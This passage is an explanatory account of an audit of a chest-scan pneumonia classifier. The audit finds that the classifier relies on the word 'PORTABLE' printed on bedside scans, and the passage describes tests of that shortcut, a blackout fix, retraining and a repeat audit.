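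Next, the auditor blacks out the rectangle around the lungs. The classifier still predicts pneumonia in 17 of the 24 bedside scans, but only 47 of the other 1,576. This suggests that it is using something outside the lungs. However, it wasn't trained on scans with a black rectangle, so the auditor also tests the word on intact scans.

The auditor takes 300 scans that don't contain the word "PORTABLE" and that both the doctors and the classifier labeled free of pneumonia. Pasting "PORTABLE" into its usual corner makes the classifier report pneumonia in 120 of them. A meaningless word of the same size and brightness does so in 9, and "BEDSIDE", which another hospital uses, does so in 12. Moving "PORTABLE" to the opposite corner reduces the number to 36. The classifier has evidently learned to use this particular word, mainly in its usual position.

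The word carries some medical information, because patients who are too ill to leave their beds may be more likely to have pneumonia. But the classifier's task is to find signs of pneumonia in the scan. It would also treat the same patient differently at a hospital that labels bedside scans "BEDSIDE".

The hospitals could black out the lettering before every scan reaches the classifier. In the sample, this would prevent 10 of the 12 false alarms on bedside scans, but the classifier would miss three of the 10 cases of pneumonia. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate, so the auditor collects more bedside scans before recommending a change. The report includes the table of steps, the number of rejected scans and the results of every edit.

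The larger sample confirms that the blackout causes missed cases. The developers therefore train a new classifier with the blackout built into its software, so that lettering is removed from scans in training, audit and use. The new classifier may have learned other cues, such as the position of the shoulders or the tubes over a patient's chest, so the auditor repeats the whole audit on a new sample of raw scans.
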